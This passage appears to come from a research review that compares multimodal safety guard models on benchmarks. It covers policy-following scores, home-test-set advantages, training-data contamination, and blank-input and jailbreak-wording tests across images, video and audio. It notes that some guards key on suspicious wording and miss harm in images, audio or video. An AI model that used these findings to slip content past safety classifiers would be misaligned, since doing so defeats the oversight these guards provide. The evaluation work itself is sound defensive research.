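*SingGuard*'s category results suggest that Google's advantage on its own test doesn't come from the choice of categories alone. Google's policies cover both sexual content and violence, but LlavaGuard led ShieldGemma 2 by 15 points on the sexual content set and 25 on the violence set. Google also wrote the detailed rules, generated the test images and trained ShieldGemma 2 partly on images from an internal generation process, all of which could favour its guard. The outside sets may favour LlavaGuard, for example by counting nudity as harmful where Google's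 rule would allow it.

Even within one category, a score depends on exactly where the policy sets the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. Changing the policy while keeping the image fixed tests this directly.

### When the same image is both safe and unsafe

Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftBench, which has 2,000 test cases made from 265 images, so each image appears with seven or eight different sets of policies. The benchmark has 28 policies across seven categories, including nudity, violence, privacy and text inside images. Each case gives the guard one policy from every category, and the correct answer is "unsafe" if any of the seven blocks the image.

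For example, the benchmark's policies for social media, lingerie shops and creative communities allow a photograph of someone in swimwear, but a family-safety policy blocks it. A recognizable face is acceptable on a social network but not in a street-view service or a bank's identity check. The bank's policy blocks every image that doesn't show an identity document or bank card, including landscapes.

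Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a licence plate. A program then produced the labels by using fixed rules to apply each policy to the majority answers. People who took the test matched the labels in 88% of cases on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other, so most of the labels are sensible, but some are open to dispute.

Ordinary accuracy and F1 can reward a guard that ignores the policy. Song and colleagues therefore added a paired score, the Policy Shift Score. For each image and category, they list every pair of cases in which one policy allows the image and another blocks it. A pair counts only if the guard gets both cases right:

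score for one image and category = pairs with both verdicts right / all such pairs

The final score is the average over all images and categories that have at least one pair. The swimwear photograph has three pairs, since the family policy can be paired with each of the other three policies. A guard that always passes the photograph is right in three of four cases but scores zero. A guard that correctly blocks it under the family policy but wrongly blocks it for the lingerie shop is also right in three of four cases, but scores two thirds.

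| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 67% | 0% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1% | 4.5% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion | 76.9% | 72.1% |

The top two rows are calculations, and the others are Song and colleagues' averages over the two halves of the benchmark. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right because both verdicts in a pair must be correct. All four existing guards in the table score well below that, which means they usually give the same verdict whatever the policy.

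On the half of the benchmark that uses policies from PolicyShiftGuard's training, Llama Guard 4's accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged about 20% of the images the policies block and 16% of those they allow. The same figures for the smaller GuardReasoner-VL are about 84% and 80%. Its F1 is three times Llama Guard 4's, but it is hardly better at following the policies.

Llama Guard 4's poor results are partly excusable because a prompt with seven custom policies is very different from the input Meta designed it for. This applies less to ShieldGemma 2, which Google designed to follow the exact wording of the policy in its prompt. But ShieldGemma 2 checks only one policy at a time, and Google warns that it is highly sensitive to how a policy is phrased.

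Guards can learn this task. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on matched cases in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. Its paired score was 74% on the policies it was trained on and 70% on new ones, though its F1 fell from 87% to 67%. *SingGuard* reports a smaller gain on its own changing-rules test, from 65% accuracy for an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to 74% for its guard. Flagging everything on that test would give 50% accuracy.

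Song and colleagues also report accuracy by category, but a guard can score well in a mostly safe category by rarely flagging anything. In the half with familiar policies, nearly all the cases of text inside images are safe, and most of the nudity cases are unsafe. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny general-purpose model that passed almost everything as safe, was 100% accurate on text inside images and 17% accurate on nudity, with an overall F1 of 3.5%. Llama Guard 4 was 88% accurate on text and 35% accurate on nudity, which is what one would expect from a guard that seldom flags anything, so these scores are weak evidence that it handles text better than nudity.

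## How well does a guard do on data it was not built on?

PolicyShiftGuard did worse under policies it wasn't trained on, but other things can change after training too. A guard trained on news photographs may have to check AI-generated paintings, and video or sound would differ even more from its training data. Cross-dataset generalization is how well a guard performs on test sets whose source, style or labelling rules it wasn't trained on. Most guards lose some of their lead on test sets their own developers didn't make, and in a few cases all of it.

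### What can change

| Change | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Image source | From stock photographs to memes | Test on a dataset the guard never trained on, relabelled under the guard's own policy |
| Visual style | From photographs to generated oil paintings | Leave one image generator out of training, or restyle the same images |
| Labelling rules | A rifle on a table becomes unsafe | Leave a harm category or policy out of training |
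| Prevalence | From 40% unsafe to 0.1% | Change the mix of test items, and compare recall and false positive rate instead of F1 |

Developers usually test a guard on a random part of their own dataset that was held out from training. This shows whether the guard has memorized its training images, but it tests none of the changes in the table, because the training and test images come from the same sources and follow the same rules. Testing on another team's dataset tends to introduce all of these changes at once, so a lower score can't be traced to any one of them.

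*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates some of these changes in its test of a guard that checks an assistant's written reasoning as well as its answer. Half of the 2,000 test items have nearly the same mix of categories as the training data, and the other half come from outside benchmarks, including one of images designed to get past safety measures. Three experts checked the labels in both halves, so a gap between the two scores would mostly reflect the new material rather than different labelling rules. The test set also includes text responses from three commercial models that supplied no training data.

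Wang and colleagues used seven image generators for SafeAtlas-VL and recorded which one made each picture. Researchers could therefore do the same for pictures by training a guard on those from six of the generators and testing it on those from the seventh.

### The advantage of a home test set

In Wang and colleagues' tests, LlavaGuard had an F1 of 75.6% on its own test set, the best of 13 models. On VLGuard it scored 36.7%, and only Llama Guard 3 Vision did worse. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Shieldstral*, which compares their guard of the same name with others. LlavaGuard came first on the LlavaGuard test set, with 81.4%, but Shieldstral beat it on VLGuard and UnsafeBench.

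The gap is even larger for LLaVAShield. *SingGuard* reports that LLaVAShield's F1 is 99% on the requests in MMDS, the dialogue dataset Huang and colleagues built along with the guard, but 61% on UnsafeBench.

These gaps overstate the advantage, because some test sets are simply harder than others or contain fewer unsafe items. A fairer way is to see how a guard's lead over some other model changes:

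home advantage = lead on the guard's own test set − lead elsewhere

The table applies this to four guards, in F1 points. HarmImageTest is a set of 3,295 images that Liu and colleagues assembled for GuardReasoner-VL. A negative lead means the guard was behind.

| Guard | Compared with | Lead at home | Lead elsewhere | Home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | GPT-5.1 | 19, on MMDS requests | −8, on VLGuard, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V | 27 |
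| PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V | 13, on UnsafeBench | 3, on five outside sets | 10 |
| LlavaGuard | SafeAtlas Guard, 8 billion | 4, on its own set | −3, on HarmImageTest | 7 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion | SafeAtlas Guard, 8 billion | −6, on HarmImageTest | −5, on LlavaGuard's set | −1 |

Three of the four guards do better on their own data. The size of this advantage is only a rough guide because it depends on which guards are compared. If SafeGuard-VL, another image guard, replaced SafeAtlas Guard in the third row, LlavaGuard's advantage on its own data would be 16 points. GuardReasoner-VL does not do better on its own data, even though its training included most of the images from the sources behind HarmImageTest.

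SafeAtlas Guard has a home advantage too, since its lead on SafeAtlas-Bench shrank on outside sets.

### Overfitting or a better match?

A guard may score higher on its own test set than on others because it has overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. It may also score higher because its own test set follows its policy and tests the kind of judgment it was built to make. If an operator adopts the guard's policy, the guard may still do well on new images in the second case, but it will do badly if it has overfitted.

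Much of LlavaGuard's drop on VLGuard comes from a difference in task. LlavaGuard classifies images, but VLGuard labels an image together with an instruction. Of VLGuard's 1,000 unsafe pairs, 558 combine a harmless image with an unsafe instruction. A guard that classified every image correctly but ignored the instructions would flag only the 442 harmful images, for a recall of 44% and an F1 of 61%.

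HarmImageTest is a better comparison because it has no instructions. LlavaGuard scored 65.7% on it, which is 10 points, rather than 39, below its score on its own test data.

Helff and colleagues also had people review LlavaGuard's assessments of images from five outside datasets, three of photographs and two of generated images. The reviewers agreed with 88% of its safety ratings, close to its balanced accuracy of 91% on its own test set (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe items). People are more likely to agree with an answer they are shown than to come up with it themselves, so 88% is probably too high. Still, this result and the one on HarmImageTest suggest that LlavaGuard works reasonably well on new images and that its worst scores come from being asked a different question.

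The evidence of overfitting is stronger for LLaVAShield. UnsafeBench has no dialogue, so a guard built for dialogues might be expected to score low on it. But LLaVAShield also scored only 59% on SPA-VL and 64% on BeaverTails-V, which do have requests and responses. Two of its other 99% scores in *SingGuard* are on MM-SafetyBench and VLSBench, which have only harmful queries and so don't test whether it can recognise safe ones. The guard separates safe from unsafe almost perfectly in MMDS and much less well elsewhere. Different labelling rules could explain some of that gap, but a gap this wide probably also reflects features peculiar to the MMDS dialogues.

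The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from Qu and colleagues, who trained three classifiers on the same part of UnsafeBench. Two use CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. In linear probing, a small classifier is trained on the numbers for each image. In prompt learning, CLIP compares the image with two descriptions, one safe and one unsafe, and training adjusts the descriptions. The third classifier, PerspectiveVision, is a version of the general-purpose model LLaVA.

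| Classifier | F1 on UnsafeBench's test part | Average F1 on five outside sets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 86% | 70% |
| PerspectiveVision | 84% | 81% |
| Prompt learning | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-4V, without this training | 72% | 79% |

The outside averages are plain means of the five published scores. Qu and colleagues give higher averages for every row except prompt learning.

Linear probing ranked first on UnsafeBench, its training dataset, but last on the outside datasets. Its accuracy fell 16 points on the outside datasets, while that of prompt learning rose 11. Both methods used the same training images, labels and underlying model, so a better policy match can't explain the difference. Choosing between the two on UnsafeBench alone would have favored the one that transfers worse. Scores varied widely across the outside datasets, however. All four models scored above 95% on a set of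 nude and non-nude images, while linear probing scored only 37% on the Socio-Moral Image Database.

### Did the guard train on the test set?

GuardReasoner-VL had the highest F1 scores among the open models on UnsafeBench (84%) and Hateful Memes (87%) in *SingGuard*'s tests, but it was trained on images from both datasets. Liu and colleagues pooled images from five collections, including these two, and used 80% for training and 20% for HarmImageTest. They also trained the guard on half of SPA-VL's training data. Their hateful memes came from the processed version in VLGuard, so VLGuard partly overlaps with the guard's training data too.

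The guard may have been trained on some of the images it was later tested on. UnsafeBench has an official test set of 2,040 images, but Liu and colleagues describe only their own split and don't say whether they kept those images out of training. If they pooled the whole dataset and split it at random, about 1,630 of the 2,040 would have ended up in training, but none would have if they used only the official training set.

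The scores don't show whether the guard was trained on the test images. It scored 71% on HarmImageTest in Liu and colleagues' own run, so 84% on one of that dataset's sources looks suspiciously high. But PerspectiveVision also scored 84% on UnsafeBench, using images that Qu and colleagues had kept out of its training. A guard can therefore reach that score by training on other images from the same dataset, labelled by the same people.

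Training on part of UnsafeBench also seems close to necessary for scoring well on it. In the results from Qu and colleagues and *SingGuard*, every model that scored above 75% had done so. The best of the others were GPT-4V and the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B, both at 72%. Ranking GuardReasoner-VL above ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench therefore compares a guard that trained on the dataset with one that didn't, and gives little evidence of which would do better on an operator's images.

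The guards in *SingGuard* have the same advantage. Ant Group built them using the training or development parts of datasets that also appear in its evaluation, including UnsafeBench, BeaverTails-V and MMDS, and kept the official test parts for scoring. This is a legitimate way to build a good guard, and the paper describes it openly. But SingGuard's average F1 of 91% over eight sets with text and images is mostly a result on familiar kinds of data, while several of its competitors had not been trained on those kinds of data.

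LLaVAShield's 99% on MMDS may have a similar problem. *SingGuard* lists 4,484 dialogues in the MMDS test set, but Wang and colleagues give that figure for the entire dataset, including the training part. The table may just list the total. If the evaluation used every dialogue, however, LLaVAShield had trained on many of them, and its 27-point home advantage would be partly due to memorization.

A guard's training data can include test images by accident, even if its developers avoid every public training set. SafeAtlas-VL includes pictures from search engines and from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. LlavaGuard's test images come partly from Google and Bing, and UnsafeBench's photographs also come from web pages. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates within their own collection by matching images whose CLIP embeddings had a similarity above 0.95. The same comparison between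 training and test images would show how much they overlap, and it would take little compute for any guard.

### Photographs and generated images

Generated images differ from photographs in measurable ways. Qu and colleagues found that the AI-generated half of UnsafeBench was noisier and more complex than the web half, and that CLIP's numbers for the two halves formed separate groups. They then compared how well older classifiers and general-purpose models did on each half. These are the F1 scores for sexual images:

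| Classifier | Training images | Web images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Not given | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| NSFW_Detector | Web images | 78.3% | 67.8% |
| NudeNet | Photographs | 65.0% | 59.6% |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated images | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4V | General | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA | General | 67.4% | 86.6% |

The two classifiers known to have been trained on real images scored lower on generated images than on real ones, while the one trained on generated images scored higher on generated images. A difference in prevalence can't explain this pattern, because it would shift all the scores in the same direction.

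The filter's 11-point fall may have another cause. Most of the generated images came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator with the filter built in. If the filter was on when people made the images, those it flagged would never have reached the gallery, and the test would contain mainly those it had missed.

Training source doesn't explain everything, either. Q16 was trained only on real images, and its F1 on violence was lower for generated images (61%) than for web images (69%). But its F1 on shocking images was higher for generated images (84%, against 63%), and it also did better on generated images of self-harm, politics and health. Some of these differences could come from different shares of unsafe images within each category. In UnsafeBench as a whole, 36% of the web images and 44% of the generated ones are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 53% on web images and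 61% on generated ones. GPT-4V's overall F1 was almost the same on both, at 71%, so it did slightly worse on the generated images relative to that baseline.

Qu and colleagues noticed that classifiers often missed nudity or violence in an artistic style, and images laid out as a grid of smaller pictures. To test both features directly, they took real images that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector or Q16 had classified correctly and made six oil-painting versions of each, from faint to strong, and three grids, from two by two to four by four. After checking by hand that the variants kept the original content, they had 17 originals and 153 variants. Accuracy generally fell as the style got stronger or the grid got larger.

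This is good evidence that style matters, because the content stayed the same. But the test was small, and part of the drop came from using only originals the classifier had got right, since even random changes to its verdicts could then only lower the score. The grids also shrink the picture, so a collage of ordinary photographs might lower the score too. The steady decline with stronger styles is harder to explain by these limitations.

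It is less clear how much of this still applies to newer image generators. Qu and colleagues collected their images by 2024, and they list the reliance on Stable Diffusion as a limitation. Later studies cover newer generators but don't repeat the comparison between photographs and generated images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested guards on pictures from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but all their images were generated, so the results can't show whether photographs would have been easier. Chu and colleagues came closer with matched pairs of hateful pictures, but replacing a person with an animal or toy changes the picture's subject as well as its style.

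Qu and colleagues propose including generated images in training as a remedy. PerspectiveVision's training data included them, and the model beat GPT-4V by 10 points on MultiHeaded's dataset of 800 generated images and by an average of 3 points across all five outside datasets. Helff and colleagues also say that LlavaGuard would benefit from more synthetic images.

### What has improved transfer?

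SafeAtlas Guard is the best-documented case of a guard that does well on data it was not built on. Wang and colleagues trained it on none of the outside datasets used to test it, yet the largest version averaged 79.7% F1 over seven tasks with images. The best guard from another team, the smaller GuardReasoner-VL, averaged 75.6%, even though it was trained on data from at least two of the sources involved.

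The outside datasets were not fully separate from the guard's development. Wang and colleagues used validation data from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL to map guard verdicts to safety levels. GuardReasoner-VL, which helped label the training data, had also learned from SPA-VL and could have carried some of that into the labels. In addition, they chose a separate threshold for their guard on each benchmark, using the benchmark's validation data where it existed, while the other guards kept their standard decision rules.

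The first of these concerns can be checked by splitting the seven tasks:

| Tasks | SafeAtlas Guard, 8 billion | GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL | 81.0% | 77.3% | 3.7 |
| VLGuard, HarmImageTest and LlavaGuard's set | 78.1% | 73.3% | 4.7 |
| All seven | 79.7% | 75.6% | 4.1 |

SafeAtlas Guard's lead is slightly larger on the three datasets not used in the mapping, so the mapping doesn't seem to have inflated the result. Its scores range from 94% on VLGuard to 68% on HarmImageTest. It probably hasn't solved image moderation under other people's rules, even if it handles them better than most guards.

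SafeAtlas Guard also averaged 83.7% on four text-only sets without any text-only training, compared with 82.5% for Qwen3Guard, a dedicated text guard. This result is less surprising because Qwen3Guard helped label SafeAtlas Guard's training data.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed. The figures are average F1 over the 11 outside tasks, across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters:

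| Training method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the items on which all three guards agreed | 67.8% to 68.3% |
| All five safety levels | 77.9% to 78.7% |
| Five levels, with a continuous score read from the label probabilities | 79.6% to 80.9% |
| Five levels, with a separate scoring part that knows their order | 79.8% to 80.9% |
| The same, with softened boundaries between levels | 80.4% to 81.2% |

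The continuous score produced the second-largest gain, about two points, behind the gain from the disputed items. Some of the two points may come from the choice of thresholds, since a score, unlike a fixed label, can be cut at whatever point suits each benchmark. Model size hardly mattered, as the model with 8 billion parameters finished less than a point ahead of the one with 2 billion.

More training data improved performance at every model size, but the gains leveled off between half of the 1.5 million items and all of them. Another million items of the same kind would probably add little. The experiment varied only the amount of data, so it doesn't show whether a guard trained on the same number of items from fewer sources would have generalized as well.

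Calvi and colleagues used text items to test how well Shieldstral transfers to new categories. They wrote a second taxonomy of 52 detailed categories, none of which exactly matches a training category, and asked Shieldstral whether each text fell into a given one. Many of the categories that did not apply were easy to mistake for the right one, such as physical violence for a text about kidnapping. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall and the share of items that belong to the category in question, which is about 62%.

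| Version of Shieldstral | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on public datasets | 46% | 8% | 61% |
| Trained on generated examples as well | 95% | 50% | 84% |
| Blend of both versions and a general-purpose model | 86% | 12% | 89% |
| Answering "yes" to everything | 100% | 100% | 77% |

The first version's score of 61% is well below what a program would get by always answering "yes". The second version scored 84%, but it gained most of its F1 by answering "yes" far more often, including to half of the items that didn't fit the category. Calvi and colleagues are therefore too generous when they treat the 61% as a sign that public data alone lets a guard generalize to unseen policies, and the rise to 84% as a further large gain.

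The blend is an improvement because it keeps most of the recall with a quarter of the false positives. The same language models wrote both this validation set and the generated training examples, so a shared style could have raised the blend's score. But on a final test set written by different models, the blend scored 91%.

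## Does the guard judge the image and sound, or only the accompanying text?

Shieldstral's results on new categories came from text alone. A guard for images, sound and video can also score well by reading only the accompanying words, if those words reveal the harm. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who built SafeAtlas-VL, tested for this directly in *Omni-UBench*. Their benchmark has 183,977 samples from 37 sources, and 78% are unsafe. More than half of the samples are jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past safety measures. The main comparison covers seven general-purpose models and eight guards.

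### Safety, utility and reliability

Each model gets three scores out of 100. Safety measures how well it detects harmful content, using recall or F1 depending on the source. Utility is its accuracy on harmless material, such as general questions about pictures. Reliability is 100 minus its false positive rate, in percent, on two special tests. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

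balanced score = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3)

The balanced score is the geometric mean of safety, utility and reliability, so high scores can't easily offset a very low one. A guard that flagged nothing would score 0 for safety and 100 for utility and reliability. Its ordinary average would be 67, but its balanced score would be 0. Flagging everything would also give a balanced score of 0, because utility would be 0. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, scored 80 for safety, 35 for utility and 12 for reliability, which gives a balanced score of 32.

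The equal weighting is harder to defend. OmniGuard's larger version had the best balanced score of the dedicated guards, at 86.0. A version of Qwen3-Omni-30B that Wang, Chen and colleagues trained as a guard had a calculated score of 85.7. But OmniGuard scored 67 for safety, while the tuned Qwen model scored 87. If safety made up half the balanced score instead of a third, the Qwen model would lead by 86 to 81.

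The weights inside the safety score are uneven too. The score for ordinary harmful content is the average of the scores for text, images, audio and video, each of which is averaged over its sources. As a result, each of the 150 image-text pairs in SIUO counts about 56 times as much as each of the 5,083 texts in ToxicChat. The utility score comes from general question sets, which are much easier to pass than the harmless but sensitive images in SingGuard-Bench.

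### Blank images and silent recordings

The first reliability test removes the harmful content and checks whether the guard still flags what is left. The evaluator takes harmful items from existing datasets and replaces each image with a white picture of the same size, each sound clip with silence of the same length, each video with an empty clip, and each text with a repeated mask word. The evaluator then runs the guard and counts every "unsafe" verdict as a false positive.

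Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged an average of 87% of the emptied inputs across the four types. MultiGuard, a small classifier that works from a larger model's internal representations, flagged 77%. Wang, Chen and colleagues built their own version of MultiGuard, so the original may behave differently. OmniGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni (a successor to GuardReasoner-VL that adds video and audio), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 all flagged none or almost none of the emptied inputs.

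A blank image with a harmful text shouldn't count as safe. *Omni-UBench* gives an example of an unsafe input that pairs an image with the question "How to rob a bank?", which is harmful whatever the image shows. It doesn't specify whether the test keeps such text when it blanks the image. Few harmful texts can have remained, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged less than 0.5% of the requests with blanked images but practically all the harmful texts in HarmBench, a text benchmark. If the text was blanked too, a guard can pass by not flagging empty input, so passing isn't evidence that it uses the image.

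Failing the test is more informative than passing it. The blanked image requests come from MM-SafetyBench and VLSBench, which pairs harmful images with harmless text. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B flagged 59% of the original requests and 68% of the blanked ones, so its recall on the originals is very weak evidence that it recognized anything harmful in them.

Training can cause this problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o-4.5, another general-purpose model, as a guard, and its recall on two sets of harmful audio rose from 39% to 79%. The share of silent clips it flagged rose from zero to 96%. It still let through 99% of the ordinary spoken questions in VoiceBench, so it hadn't started flagging all audio. Silence may be unlike anything in its training data. A high flag rate on silent clips shows that the guard can answer "unsafe" without any harmful content, but it may still use the sound in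 normal recordings.

### Harmless pictures with suspicious wording

For the second test, Wang, Chen and colleagues collected phrases that recur in multimodal jailbreak datasets, such as a request for the best way to carry out the activity in the image. They paired these phrases at random with ordinary images, sound clips and videos. They treated all the pairs as harmless, so any flag is a false positive.

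The table shows the share of items each model flagged. The first column combines the published recall on VLSBench and MM-SafetyBench, and the third comes from accuracy on MME, the general question set that supplied the ordinary images.

| Model | Harmful image requests | The same requests, blanked | Ordinary images, ordinary questions | Ordinary images, suspicious wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 91% | 99% | 93% | 79% |
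| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 59% | 68% | 3% | 45% |
| MultiGuard | 83% | 79% | 0% | 84% |
| Tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B | 85% | 49% | 0% | 47% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7 billion | 95% | 0% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| OmniGuard, 7 billion | 46% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

GuardReasoner-Omni flagged none of the blanked requests, so it passed the first test, but it failed the second by flagging 74% of the harmless pictures with suspicious wording. The pictures in the last two columns come from the same source, so most of the difference between the columns comes from the wording. For MultiGuard, changing the wording raised the share of flagged items from zero to 84%.

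Random pairing may occasionally produce a request that really is harmful, but OmniGuard flagged only 3%, so this can't explain rates of 74% or 84%. A better defence of the guards is that the wording is a useful warning sign, and an operator who rarely sees it in normal traffic might be happy to block every request that contains it. But if a guard relies on the wording, high recall on MM-SafetyBench, where it is common, is poor evidence that the guard understands images. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as a guard, its recall on MM-SafetyBench rose from 65% to 100%, while the share of harmless pictures it flagged because of such wording rose from 45% to 88%. The training data included examples from MM-SafetyBench, all of them unsafe.

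OmniGuard passed both tests, but it flagged fewer than half of the harmful image requests. A program that never flagged anything would pass both tests perfectly, so the results are informative only alongside recall.

### Harm that arises only from the combination

SIUO pairs images with text that are each safe alone but unsafe together. A guard that judges only the text or only the image should miss nearly all of these pairs. Average recall over the 15 models was 39%. OmniGuard's larger version caught 8%, GuardReasoner-Omni 73% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 71%. Gemini's result is more convincing than GuardReasoner-Omni's because Gemini flagged only 2% of ordinary image questions, while GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 21%.

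Several pictures can also combine to imply harm without any text. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three images: scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 of the paper's 287 harmful image sets (5.6%) and two of its 287 safe ones. This failure was partly predictable, because the guard often passes images that come without a request.

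OpenAI's moderation service flagged 47 of the harmful sets (16.4%) and 10 of the safe ones. Lv and colleagues had to merge each set into a single picture for this service, which probably lowered its score. The same merging cut GPT-5.4's recall from 76% to 59%.

With separate images, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only 6% of the safe sets, so the task is far from impossible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had higher recall (94%) but got a third of the safe sets wrong, which Lv and colleagues interpret as a tendency to overpredict harm. However, the model's published precision and recall imply that it flagged 47 safe sets and gave no usable verdict on another 47.

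Lv and colleagues also trained their own guard, MiShield, for this task. It caught 92% of the harmful sets and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones, while the model it started from caught 45% and wrongly flagged 4%. However, the training and test data come from the same collection. Most of the harmful sets are AI-generated, so if more of the safe ones are photographs, MiShield may have learned to use that difference.

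A paired test is harder to pass with such shortcuts. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave the same picture a harmful caption and a harmless one, and counted how often a model got both versions right. The best result was about 35% of 457 pairs. On 1,050 pairs of hateful memes in which the picture changed instead, the best result was about 25%, the same as random guessing. These were general-purpose models, so dedicated guards might do better or worse.

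The models' written explanations suggest that they mostly recognized the image and the text but failed to connect them. A grading model rated their use of each as adequate in at least 87.5% of 96 examples, but rated their account of why the combination was harmful as adequate in only 52% to 76%. Asking models to describe the picture and the words separately before judging them together considerably raised the open models' average macro F1 on these captions, but did not reliably help on real memes.

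Another approach is to remove the image and measure how much the score falls. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) did this with general-purpose models on 400 items whose text was written to reveal nothing about the image. Performance fell most on the unsafe items. If a benchmark's text reveals the harm, the drop would be smaller, even for a guard that reads images well.

Xiang and colleagues replaced the images in their test set with written captions and tested three text-only guards on it. All three did worse than the researchers' own guard, GuardTrace-VL, which received the images. Their conclusion that captions leave out important visual evidence is plausible, but the text-only guards are also different models with different training. Running GuardTrace-VL on the captions would isolate the effect of the image.

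### Why is recall so low on video?

*Omni-UBench* also reports recall for each type of input, on harmful requests from two benchmarks that present them in several forms:

| Input | Average of the models | GuardReasoner-Omni, 7 billion | OmniGuard, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Image | 89% | 97% | 93% |
| Audio | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| Video | 42% | 8% | 26% |
| Text and video | 76% | 73% | 53% |
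| Text, video and audio | 93% | 98% | 87% |

Even the 42% average for video overstates how well the guards judge it, because two of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard, caught nearly all the harmful videos but also flagged about half of the empty ones. Without those two, the average is 31%. Recall rises steeply when text accompanies the video and again when there is sound, which suggests that the models get much of their evidence from the words.

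The guards' developers report much better video results. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 7-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 96% on XD-Violence and 90% on UCF-Crime, two video collections of violent or criminal events. Both also supplied training data. The model's accuracy was 57% on FVC, a set of verified and debunked user videos that was not a training source.

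The same split appears within *Omni-UBench*. GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 97% on SafeWatch and a recall of 100% on Video-SafetyBench, both of which Zhu, Liu and colleagues list as training sources. It caught 8% on the unfamiliar videos in the table. *Omni-UBench* describes the guard as covering text, images and video, so it may have tested a version from before audio was added. Still, the gap is so wide that familiarity with the test material explains the high scores better than a general ability to judge video does.

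High scores on some video sets are also weak evidence that a guard follows events over time. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested guards built for still images by giving them 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and flagging the video if they flagged any frame. GuardReasoner-VL scored 86% on XD-Violence this way, so many of those videos evidently contain at least one frame that shows violence on its own. A set in which every frame is harmless and only the order of events is dangerous would test video understanding much better.

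### Does the audio score measure sound or words?

In *Omni-UBench*, guards detect harmful audio about as often as harmful text, with an average recall of 90% for audio and 86% for text. One likely reason is that much of the audio in safety tests is text read aloud by a computer. *Omni-UBench* doesn't explain how this audio was made, but at least one of its other audio sets consists of written prompts turned into speech.

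OmniGuard scored much lower on human speech than on a text benchmark converted to speech. Zhu, Wen and colleagues converted WildGuardMix into speech, and the larger OmniGuard model had an F1 of 88% on it. Its F1 was 44% on the English part of MuTox, a set of human speech labelled for toxicity. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found a similar gap for GuardReasoner-Omni. It scored 100% on a spoken version of AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests, and 45% on MuTox.

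The share of harmful examples in each set explains part of the gap. The accuracy and F1 figures that Zhu, Wen and colleagues report for several models imply that between 16% and 34% of the MuTox clips are toxic. Flagging every clip would therefore give an F1 between 27% and 51%, so OmniGuard's 44% may be well above that baseline or slightly below it. On the synthesized set, the baseline is between 56% and 66%, and OmniGuard clearly beats it. The two sets also define harm differently, so the voice recordings alone can't explain the gap.

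OmniGuard's training experiments are better evidence that the audio score depends mainly on words. The guard's average F1 on the two audio sets was 65.8% with its full training data and 65.1% when Zhu, Wen and colleagues left out all the audio. Leaving out the text instead made the guard worse on the spoken version of WildGuardMix. They rightly present these results as successful transfer between types of input, but the results also mean that a guard needs almost no safety training on sound to do well on these tests.

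In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) argue that reading text prompts aloud adds no real audio challenge. Their benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, includes harmful sounds without speech, such as gunfire and screams. It also includes speech that is unsafe partly because of who seems to be talking, such as a child's voice combined with sexual content. On the speech part, Google's Gemini 3 judged the content correctly in 93% of cases. When it also had to identify the speaker as a child, a particular celebrity or neither, it got both right in only 36%. OpenAI's GPT-Audio fell from 85% to 29%.

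This shows that judging the words is much easier than the full task, but it overstates how much harm the models miss. Identifying a celebrity by voice is hard, and a guard can correctly flag a fraudulent message without knowing whose voice it imitates. Kang and colleagues' AudioGuard scored 83% on the combined task using a component that covers more than 6,000 known speakers.

For all six systems, the published accuracy on the speaker alone is identical to the accuracy on speaker and content together. This is only possible if every system judged the content correctly whenever it got the speaker right, including one that was wrong about the content almost half the time. One column may repeat the other. Gemini 3's accuracy on sounds without speech also differs between two tables, at 75% in one and 57% in the other, although the two should be equal.

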